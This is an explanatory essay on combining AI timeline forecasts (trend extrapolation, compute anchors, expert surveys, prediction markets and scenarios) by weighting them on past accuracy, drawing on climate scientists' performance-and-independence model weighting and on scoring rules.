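# Weighting AI forecasting methods by their past accuracy when track records are short

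## Which methods are used to forecast AI, and what does it mean to weight them?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Most attention goes to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as systems that match skilled people across most intellectual work, and of transformative AI, meaning systems that would change the economy on a very large scale. Forecasters use several methods to estimate when these will arrive, and the results differ by decades.

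Someone who has to act on AI forecasts, such as an official drafting a safety law, can rely on one method or combine several by giving each a weight. Equal weighting gives every method the same weight. Performance weighting gives more weight to methods whose past forecasts came closer to what happened, as some climate scientists do with their models. In both cases the weight applies to the method, a repeatable way of producing forecasts, rather than to the person or team using it.

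### What goes into each method and what comes out

Trend extrapolation continues a measured curve into the future. The most familiar curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80% success, based on over a hundred software tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same set. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasters can use these measurements and an assumed shape for the curve to estimate when AI will reach each task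 length. A working month of 167 hours is 200 times as long as 50 minutes, or about 7.6 doublings. Counting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AI would reach that length in the summer of 2029 if the horizon doubled every seven months. It would do so in the autumn of 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, the rate that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's plot.

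A compute anchor is an estimate of the computation needed to train a very capable AI, which forecasters turn into a date using trends in price, spending and algorithms. The main example is a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes in a review of timeline models. Cotra took her anchors from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the total that evolution performed to produce one. She then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would come to need less computation, and how much more developers would be willing to spend. The forecast is the year in which developers can first afford the required computation. The anchors run from about 10^24 operations at the low end of the lifetime estimate to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution estimate. Even if the affordable amount grew tenfold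 every year, choosing one extreme over the other would shift the date by 28 years, so Cotra weighted the anchors to get a single spread of dates.

Expert surveys collect the opinions of people who work in the field. AI Impacts, a research group, has run one series of surveys since 2016. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves into one (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Fitting and merging the curves both take judgement, as does choosing whom to ask. For the latest round, run in December 2024, the organisers invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented,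 because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the organisers drew the list of invitees.

Forecasting platforms and real-money prediction markets also rely on opinion, but they reward accuracy. On a platform such as Metaculus, users enter probabilities on questions with published rules for deciding the outcome, and the site combines the entries into a running forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a seasonal Metaculus tournament whose human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. On a market such as Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If the payout is one dollar, the price is roughly a probability, and a trader who thinks it is wrong can profit by betting against it. Both methods produce a probability for one narrowly worded question. The Astral Codex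 Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the sites cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that the wording of the rules leaves room for gaming.

A scenario is a written, dated account of how events might unfold. The most cited is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of its writers says the group did not think there were good scenarios that followed events all the way through. A scenario draws on its writers' models and judgement. Its output looks precise but carries no probabilities, and readers easily mistake what the dates mean. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the year by which half the probability has accumulated, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept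 2027 because it was still his mode, the most likely year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. The mode comes before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

The five methods borrow from one another. The AI Futures Project (2026) used METR's time horizons to set the amount of effective compute that a fully automated programmer would need, so a trend extrapolation is an input to something close to a compute anchor. Metaculus users can read all of this work before they enter a forecast. Two methods may agree because they share a source, and counting them as independent would then overstate the evidence.

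### How far apart the answers lie

Epoch AI's review, which uses a Metaculus figure from 11 October 2022, shows the spread of forecasts at about that time. The figures below are historical and use slightly different definitions of AGI or transformative AI. Epoch estimated some of them by fitting curves to the numbers the forecasters gave.

| Forecast | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 | Median year |
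|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's compute anchors | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | 60% | 89% | 2043 |

For his semi-informative priors, the researcher Tom Davidson set aside nearly everything known about how AI works and treated each past year of research as a failed trial. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for this situation, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds after n failures. With 64 failures from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, to 2019, the rule implies about a 20% chance of success between 2020 and 2036. But it also implies a one-in-two chance of success in the first year of research, which is absurd. Starting instead from a first-year chance of, say,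 one in 300 lowers the 20% to about 4%. Davidson chose his starting chances by looking at comparable cases, or reference classes, and the late median follows largely from that choice.

Epoch's review includes two forecasts by Cotra. Her report has a median of 2052, and her personal update, which uses the same model with different inputs, has a median of 2040. A weight for "compute anchors" has to apply to one or the other.

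Most of these numbers have since changed. Portfolio reports that the median year in the AI Impacts series for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters, people selected for high measured accuracy on short-range questions, gave a median year of 2047.

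The AI Futures Project is now at the other end. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December update, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By spring 2026 the group was moving its forecasts earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median for that milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They present several simple extrapolations. One continues the recent growth in AI systems' research judgement and gives July or September 2027. Another uses companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their staff and gives mid-2028.

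METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked inside the company, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. They report that METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. One sceptic, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), wrote that the report "is missing too much".

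Others read the same month's evidence differently. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability of somewhat under 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolated benchmarks greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can finish. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives his argument some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

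The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to the groups forecasting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which could arrive well after AI that can replace a laboratory's researchers. Wording matters even within one survey. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, but for every task it was 2042. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% thought that AGI, on a looser definition, already existed. Weighting cannot correct for these differences, so the forecasts have to concern the same event before anyone averages them.

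### The linear pool

The simplest way to combine probabilities for one event is the linear pool, a weighted average:

p = Σ w_k p_k

Here p_k is the probability that method k gives to the event, w_k is the weight on that method, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. If we treat the events in the first two rows of the table as the same and put weight w on the compute anchors, the pooled probability by 2050 is 0.47w + 0.11(1 − w), or 0.11 + 0.36w. Equal weights give 29%, and each 0.1 of weight moved from one method to the other changes the pooled probability by 3.6 percentage points.

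People's weights have differed by much more than a tenth. Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight five models. One gave the compute anchors 0.83 and the semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them 0.14 and 0.43. If each person's two weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the first person's pooled probability by 2050 is 44% and the second's is 20%. The median is even more sensitive to the weights. The pooled probability by 2100 is 0.20 + 0.58w, where w is the weight on the compute anchors. It passes one half when w is about 0.52, so a small shift from equal weights decides whether the median falls before or after 2100.

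Epoch averages the models this way because each rests on its own assumptions, and the weight is the credence that those assumptions are right. The argument holds if exactly one set of assumptions can be true, and it weakens when the models share parts. Pooling all five models gave Epoch a 27% probability by 2050 and a median of 2089. For the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch instead took the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and got a median of 2045. With equal weights on the two methods above, the geometric mean of odds gives 25% by 2050, while the linear pool gives 29%. Epoch found that its combined dates were even more sensitive to the choice of pooling rule than to the weights.

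### Scoring a forecast

Epoch's staff set its weights by judging which models deserved trust. Performance weighting would instead base the weights on scores for past forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both.

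Suppose that in April 2026 a forecaster gave a 70% chance that some AI system would reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of the year. In May, the Forecasting Research Institute notes, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the event happened. The forecaster's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and the log score is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If no system had reached three hours, the scores would have been 0.49 and 1.20. The two rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. Someone who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes, while the log score rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit.

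Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone believes the chance is q and states p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest at p = q. A similar calculation gives the same result for the log score. The absolute difference between p and the outcome o is not a proper rule, because a person who believes 70% would do best by claiming 100%.

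Turning scores into weights also requires choosing a rule. Suppose one method gave 70% to a proposition that turned out to be true, another gave it 30%, and both started with equal weight. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability the method gave to what happened and then rescales, which yields weights of 0.70 and 0.30. Weighting in inverse proportion to Brier scores yields 0.84 and 0.16. If the compute anchors and the semi-informative priors held those weights, respectively, the pooled probability of transformative AI by 2050 would rise from 29% under equal weights to 36% under the first rule and 41% under the second. Either increase would rest on one measurement of one model on software tasks.

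A longer record would make the weights more stable, but the forecasts that matter most take the longest to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI may stay open until 2100, and the questions that resolve in the meantime are mostly short-range ones about benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenues. If METR is right that AI has begun to speed up AI research, even those results come from a period whose pace of progress may not last. It is therefore unclear whether past scores can set the weights when few questions have resolved and the most important forecasts concern conditions nobody has yet seen.

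## How do climate scientists weight models by past performance?

Climate scientists also have to combine forecasts that disagree and that nobody can score for decades. Research centres build computer models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and these models project different amounts of warming for 2100 even when they are given the same emissions. The models can also simulate the recent past, which scientists have measured, so some scientists weight each model's projection by how well its simulation matches those measurements.

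The centres coordinate through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which they all run the same experiments. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are successive phases of the project, each with a new generation of models. Experiments about the future assume an emissions scenario, and climate scientists call the results projections because they hold only if emissions follow that scenario.

### One model, one vote

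Climate scientists usually combine models by averaging them with equal weights. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, call this model democracy, or "one model one vote". They list four assumptions behind it and argue that, strictly speaking, none holds: the models are reasonably independent, they are equally plausible, they scatter around reality, and the range of their projections represents how uncertain scientists really are.

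Climate models are not independent, because modelling centres share ideas and large amounts of code, so an average can count the same model more than once under different names. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes work by Boé, who counted the components that models have in common. Sharing even one identical component, such as ocean or sea-ice code, made two models' results measurably closer.

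Climate models are also not equally plausible. Some simulate almost no summer sea ice in the Arctic today, and others simulate more of it in 2100 than the Arctic has now.

If the models were independent and scattered around the truth, the variance of the error in an average of n models would be 1/n of a single model's. Abramowitz and colleagues report that the average of the CMIP3 models did not approach the observations in this way as the number of models grew. Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share.

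The range of projections is too wide if the set includes unrealistic models (Knutti and colleagues give the extreme case of a model of Venus) and too narrow if every model leaves out the same process. Scientists do not know which applies, and the answer may differ between regions and variables. Averaging AI forecasts with equal weights relies on the same four assumptions, and the first is doubtful there too, because the AI methods are partly based on one another.

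Model democracy has lasted because weighting has its own problems. Scientists can easily measure how well a model reproduces present rainfall, but they disagree on how to use that measurement to judge the model's projections. Climate modellers cannot repeatedly check a method against the outcome, as weather forecasters can. Putting most of the weight on a few models can also make a projection overconfident. Some people think it inappropriate for an international assessment to drop anyone's model.

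Knutti and colleagues find a partial solution in the philosopher Wendy Parker's 2009 proposal to ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Scientists can't say which model is best until someone defines "better", but they can often say what a model needs to get right to predict Arctic sea ice. A model may then get a high weight for sea ice and a low one for rainfall in Europe. Only a gross fault, such as a failure to conserve energy or water, would count against it for every purpose.

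### The formula

The weight that Knutti and colleagues give to model i is

w_i ∝ exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

The sum runs over all other models j, and ∝ means that the user rescales the weights to add up to one.

D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between simulated and observed values at each place and time. When several quantities, called diagnostics, are compared, the user divides each diagnostic's distances by their median across the models before combining them, so that ice measured in square kilometres and temperature in degrees count about equally. S_ij is the same kind of distance, but between models i and j.

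The numerator of the formula measures how closely a model matches the observations. It equals 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 for a model at distance σ_D and 0.02 for a model at twice that distance. The denominator measures how much the model duplicates others in the set. It is close to 1 for a model that resembles no other, so it barely affects that model's weight. For a model with one exact copy it is 2, so the original and the copy each get half the weight. One neighbour at distance σ_S makes it 1.37. A model very far from the observations therefore gets almost no weight, and adding a copy of a model leaves the combined result unchanged.

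Suppose there are three models. Model A is at distance 1 from the observations and projects 2 °C of warming. Models B and C are identical, far from A, and at distance 2 from the observations, and both project 4 °C.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one vote | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 °C |
| Formula, very large σ_D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.0 °C |
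| Formula, σ_D = 2 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.6 °C |
| Formula, σ_D = 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.1 °C |

With σ_D = 2, the top of the formula is exp(−1/4), or 0.78, for A and exp(−1), or 0.37, for B and C. Halving the last two for duplication gives 0.18 each, and rescaling gives the weights in the table. The projection changes by more than a degree between rows, even though the models and observations stay the same. A very large σ_D gives each distinct model equal weight, while a small one puts almost all the weight on the closest model. No measurement of the climate fixes σ_D directly, so users have to justify the value they choose.

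The formula's numerator looks like Bayes' rule. If a model's errors followed a normal distribution with variance σ_D²/2, one observation at distance D would multiply its weight by exp(−D²/σ_D²). Under Bayes' rule, each further independent observation multiplies the weights again, so a long record soon puts nearly all the weight on one model. In the formula, however, D is a kind of average that does not grow as the record gets longer, so σ_D alone sets how strongly the weights favour the closest models.

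The other constant, σ_S, sets how close two models must be to be treated as near-duplicates. If it is very small, every model counts as independent, and if it is very large, every model counts as a copy of all the others. In both cases the correction for duplication leaves the relative weights unchanged, so it only works for values in between. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can also penalize accurate models. Two teams that independently get closer to reality will produce similar models, and the formula will reduce the weights of both as if one had copied the other. They expect this to matter little in their application, where models were much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other.

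### Arctic sea ice

Knutti and colleagues tried the formula on September Arctic sea ice, using CMIP3 and CMIP5 models under moderate-emissions scenarios. Two of their four diagnostics were the average September ice extent from 1980 to 2013 and its trend over those years. The other two were maps of Arctic surface air temperature, one showing the average for each month and the other showing how much each month's temperature varied from year to year.

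A model might have the right amount of ice because its Arctic is too warm and another error offsets the effect. This is less likely if the model also matches the seasonal and regional pattern in the temperature maps.

With equal weights, the full set of models gave such a wide range for the end of the century that it was inconclusive. The weighted set projected a nearly ice-free Arctic in September by 2100, with a 5–95% range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. It also gave up to 2 °C more warming over the central Arctic. When Knutti and colleagues used each diagnostic alone, the ice declined either faster than in the equally weighted set or at about the same rate, so the direction of the result did not depend on combining the diagnostics.

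Weighting the models by the ice trend alone gave a fast decline, which the researchers did not trust. Part of the recent ice loss may be natural variability, and a model that reproduces all of it as a response to greenhouse gases would then lose ice too quickly in the future. The same risk exists whenever a single short trend determines the weights, because the trend reflects chance as well as the process being forecast.

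### Letting each model play the truth

Scientists cannot yet compare a projection for 2100 with what happened, so Knutti and colleagues tested the weights using the models themselves. In a perfect-model test, the tester treats one model's simulation of the past as the observed record, calculates the other models' weights from their distance to it, and uses those weights to predict the chosen model's future. Because that future has already been simulated, the tester can score the prediction at once. The tester then repeats the process for every other model.

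The test also gives a way to choose σ_D. The correlation between predicted and "true" sea ice was high for a range of values and higher for small ones. But correlation ignores the width of the projected range and does not change if every prediction is too high by the same amount. Knutti and colleagues therefore also counted how often the stand-in's future fell within the 5–95% range of the weighted prediction, which should happen about 90% of the time. It happened too rarely when σ_D was below about 0.37, so they used that value.

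When Knutti and colleagues kept only one model from each institution, the test suggested a constant of 0.57 instead of 0.37, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider. This change greatly affects the weights because the formula squares the constant inside an exponential. Before any correction for duplication, a model at distance 0.5 gets about 240 times the weight of a model at distance 1 if the constant is 0.37, and about 10 times the weight if it is 0.57. The closely related models in the larger set probably made prediction look easier than it is, although Knutti and colleagues thought the wider ranges might be overly cautious.

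Even after the obvious relatives are removed, all the remaining models may share an error. Suppose that every model leaves out a process that will add a degree of warming after 2050. The stand-in leaves it out too, so the others can predict the stand-in's future well, and the weighted ranges will contain that future as often as they should. But the real world includes the process, so the real outcome can fall outside the range. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that passing the test is "necessary but not sufficient" for a method to predict well outside the data that set its weights.

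A stricter test would use only data up to 1990 to set the weights and then score projections for 2020. Knutti and colleagues say this is rarely possible. The record up to 1990 is short and sometimes poor, and thirty years may be too little time for the effect of greenhouse gases to stand out from natural variability. Modellers have also used data since 1990 to develop their models, so the forecast would not be blind. There is also only one Earth, and a single history is too little to measure skill when chance affects the outcome. Abramowitz and colleagues describe tests that split the historical record in two, but for most purposes scientists have at most sixty years of good observations.

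### Weighting the CMIP6 models

Weighting became more pressing with CMIP6, because several of its models project much more warming than most earlier ones. Many of these "hot" models also have poor hindcasts, which are forecasts of a past period made as if its outcome were unknown. Breakthrough Institute's *Cold Water on Hot Models* describes some in which cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, almost cancelled greenhouse warming for most of the twentieth century, and temperatures then rose sharply in recent decades. These models raise the average when all models get equal weight. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* cites a *Science* paper on ocean extinction that averaged the CMIP6 models and got about 18 °C of warming by 2300 under high emissions.

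Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied an updated version of the Knutti formula to 33 CMIP6 models. They compared simulated and observed climate from 1980 to 2014 on five diagnostics. One was the temperature trend, and the other four were maps, two of temperature and two of sea-level air pressure. For each quantity, one map showed how places differed from the global average, and the other showed how much each place varied from year to year.

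The trend was the hardest diagnostic to handle because, of all those Brunner and colleagues examined, it had the strongest correlation with future warming but was also the noisiest. If a centre runs one model several times from slightly different starting conditions, the trends differ about as much between runs as between models. Brunner and colleagues compared five mixtures, from no trend to only the trend, in perfect-model tests. All five tended to improve the predictions, and the balanced ones did best at limiting the damage in bad cases. They chose to give half the weight to the trend and half to the four maps.

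They set σ_D with the same kind of coverage rule as for the sea ice. The values ranged from 0.35 to 0.58, depending on the scenario and period, and they used the mean, 0.43. They set σ_S using repeated runs of the same model. These runs differ only by chance, so the distances between them show how close two models must be to count as duplicates.

Brunner and colleagues chose the mixture and σ_D by treating CMIP6 models as the truth, so they tested the weights using 27 CMIP5 models that had played no part in those choices. They treated each CMIP5 model as the truth and left out its direct successors in CMIP6. They scored the projections with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible warming threshold and so evaluates the whole distribution. Weighting improved the median score by 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but it worsened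 the score in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, the weights lowered the projected warming, but the model treated as the truth warmed more than the unweighted average. The test is only partly out-of-sample because many CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 models.

With real observations, the best-scoring model, GFDL-ESM4, got a weight of about 0.13, roughly four times its equal share of 0.03. The three worst got about 0.001 each. All the models with a very high transient climate response (the warming by the time steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled) got less than an equal share. The correction for duplication also mattered for some models, more than doubling the weight of MIROC6, a Japanese model that resembles no other.

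Brunner and colleagues tested that correction by entering one of MIROC6's own runs as if it were a new model. The original lost almost half its weight, as it should, and no other model lost any. When they did the same with a German model that has many relatives, the original lost only about 20%, and several relatives also lost some weight. The formula had identified most of these relationships from the models' output, without any information about shared code.

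In the scenario with the highest emissions, the weights lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C. The 66% probability range narrowed by 13%, to 3.1–4.6 °C. With strong cuts in emissions, the average fell by 0.1 °C, to 1 °C, and the range narrowed by 24%. Almost all of the narrowing came from the top of the range. Brunner and colleagues also applied the weights to the transient climate response, which narrowed its 66% range from 1.6–2.5 °C to 1.6–2.2 °C.

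These changes are modest for so much data. In the high-emissions case, the width of the range fell from about 1.7 °C to 1.5 °C. The main effect was to make the hottest projections much less likely. Brunner and colleagues note that studies using only the observed warming trend reached similar conclusions. That is some reassurance, although those studies rely on much of the same temperature record and many of the same models.

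### Weights for one quantity and weights for all

Using temperature-based weights for something other than temperature would go against Parker's argument, and later work supports her caution. In *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu found that giving less weight to hot models reduced the error of future temperature projections in most but not all regions. They warn that weighting by temperature alone can produce unreliable projections. In earlier tests by Brunner and colleagues, weighting improved mid-century temperature projections almost everywhere but made them slightly worse in the North Atlantic.

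Policymakers may still want one set of weights for everything. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, write that skill is a model's ability to project a particular change, not a property of the model as such. But they had been asked for a single, simple set of weights that many separate analyses could use in a report for the Fourth National Climate Assessment of the United States. So they scored the CMIP5 models on twelve quantities over North America, including rainfall, humidity and the temperature of the coldest night. The weights changed projected temperature and rainfall only moderately, partly because the adjustments for skill and for uniqueness offset each other. Stronger weighting on fewer, targeted quantities had more effect on how confident the projections looked, and it made the choice of quantities more important.

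Changing any of the inputs can change the weights. In the review by Abramowitz and colleagues, the best subset of models depended on nearly every choice the researchers made, including which observations they used, even for a variable as well measured as air temperature. Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking of climate models*, likewise say that well-chosen metrics and an account of the uncertainty in the observations are vital to any evaluation. Knutti and colleagues ask anyone who weights models to publish the unweighted results as well, explain why each diagnostic should matter, and repeat the calculation with other data and periods. If the results change a lot, they take it as a sign that the weighting is too strong.

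Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2025), in *Forming a robust estimate of the climate state*, propose weighting models with information from earlier periods of the Earth's climate as well as from the modern record. Those earlier periods could test the models under conditions that differ more from today's, but scientists have to reconstruct the temperatures from indirect evidence.

### What the method relies on

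Brunner and colleagues based their weights on 35 years of data for the whole globe. They divided the surface into a grid of about 10,000 cells and compared each model with the observations in every cell. Neighbouring cells have similar weather, so the number of independent comparisons is far lower, but it is still high enough that one lucky match cannot decide a model's weight.

The method needs many models too. ESMValTool's *Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance (ClimWIP)*, the documentation of a software package that implements the formula, recommends using more than twenty. With fewer, the perfect-model test may find no value of σ_D that works. A large set also limits the harm from badly chosen diagnostics. If the diagnostics are unrelated to the projection, the weights are effectively random, which Knutti and colleagues point out hardly changes the average of many models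 but can change the average of a few. About five AI forecasting methods are in common use.

The models also have to produce the same quantity. Each CMIP6 model gives a temperature for every cell and year under the same scenario, so D means the same thing for every model, as does the distance between any two. The formula works on maps and time series, and Knutti and colleagues say it does not easily carry over to projections made in other ways. The distance between a survey's median year and a trend's task length is undefined until someone converts both into forecasts of the same event.

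Finally, there has to be a reason why a good fit to the past makes the projection better. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so melting sea ice causes warming, which causes more melting. A model in which this feedback is strong loses ice quickly in both the past and the future, so the observed loss helps show which models to trust. For global temperature, *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that the warming trend from 1970 to 2014 correlates well with projected warming across the CMIP6 models, which makes sense if the same response to greenhouse gases drives both.

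A model that matches the past trend can still get future warming wrong. The trend combines warming by greenhouse gases with cooling by aerosols, so a model that exaggerates both can match the record but warm too much once the air gets cleaner. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that two models may behave alike in the present climate, perhaps because their developers used the same observations, yet respond very differently to carbon dioxide. They also cite a perfect-model test in which choosing models by their average temperature improved projections for later decades, but choosing them by their temperature trend did not. Knutti and colleagues think equal weights may be the safest option when scientists do not know which past measurements matter for a projection.

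## What would count as past performance for an AI forecasting method?

Scientists can score a climate model on the past because it is a fixed piece of code. It produces the same quantities as other climate models, its builders can run it over any past decade, and another team running it would get much the same answer. AI forecasting methods rarely meet any of these conditions, so anyone weighting them must first decide what counts as a method's record.

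### One question for every method

The Knutti formula only works if all the models forecast the same thing. Suppose a scorer asks whether any AI system will reach an 80% time horizon of one working day by a given date. A trend extrapolation provides a forecast directly once the forecaster has chosen a margin of error. A market provides one if someone has opened a contract on the question, and a survey does if the organisers included it. A compute anchor provides one only after someone adds a rule for converting training computation into task length. If the scorer instead asks when AGI will arrive, the anchor and the survey both provide forecasts, but nobody can grade them yet.

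Scenarios are also hard to score, because each gives one course of events and its writers do not believe every detail. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team had to name a specific goal for its fictional AI, although they gave that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also explained why writers can't simply pick the most likely event for each month. A dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month would be left out every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. Treating each sentence of a scenario as a forecast made with certainty therefore penalizes it for being specific, while grading only its general direction is too lenient.

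Benchmark questions suit more of the methods, but benchmarks soon stop being useful. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most are useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. A forecaster in 2016 could not have named the benchmarks that mattered in 2026. Even for METR's time horizons, the series forecasters now use most, genuine forecasts go back less than two years, because METR published the series in 2025.

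The forecasts being compared also have to come from the same date. If a market gives an event a 20% chance a year ahead and a 95% chance the day before it happens, its Brier score is 0.64 on the earlier price and 0.0025 on the later one. A survey taken a year before the event can be fairly compared only with the earlier price.

### Running a method on the past

A trend rule is the easiest method to hindcast. The scorer applies the rule to the data up to some date and compares the result with what followed. But METR assembled its series in 2025 and measured the older models in retrospect. A forecaster in 2021 had no such curve, and could not have known that this measure, rather than dozens of others, would rise so steadily. A hindcast on this series therefore gives the rule credit for a choice of measure that someone made later.

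Curves also fit old data better than they predict new data. Suppose a forecaster fits a curve of the right general form, with k adjustable parameters, to n measurements whose random errors have variance σ². If the curve is linear in its parameters, its expected average squared error is σ²(1 − k/n) on the fitted points and σ²(1 + k/n) on fresh measurements of the same points. With 11 data points, a two-parameter curve has an expected error of 0.82σ² on the old data and 1.18σ² on the new, while a six-parameter curve has 0.45σ² and 1.55σ². The six-parameter curve's error is therefore about 44% smaller in the hindcast but about 31% larger on the new data. Predictions beyond the last data point usually have even larger errors.

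Surveys and markets cannot be hindcast. Researchers today cannot give the forecasts they would have made in 2005, because they know what happened. A survey's record starts with its first round, and a market's starts when trading opens.

Only part of a compute-anchor forecast can be hindcast. A scorer can take data on chip prices, spending and algorithms up to 2015, project them forward, and compare the projected training runs with real ones. This tests the input trends but not the anchor itself, which cannot be tested until a very capable AI exists. Two methods with the same input trends would get identical hindcast scores even if their anchors differed by a factor of a million.

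### A flexible model and its critic

Outsiders have examined the timelines forecast behind AI 2027 more closely than any other AI forecast. It estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who works as a computational physicist, published a long critique of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Both sides focused on the simpler of the forecast's two models.

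That model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it along a curve until it reaches the length that the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. It then moves the resulting date earlier, because AI will speed up the research in the meantime. The forecaster gives ranges for the uncertain inputs, and a program draws values from them many times to produce a spread of dates.

The team gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, even without any speed-up from AI research. titotal objected that this date does not depend on the starting horizon, so starting at 15 nanoseconds would give the same date as starting at 15 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied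 that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doubling is easier when the AI is already more capable.

They defend the general shape by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some stage be faster than exponential. That argument doesn't determine how much faster. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the 45 months become 56, and if it takes 15% less, 30.

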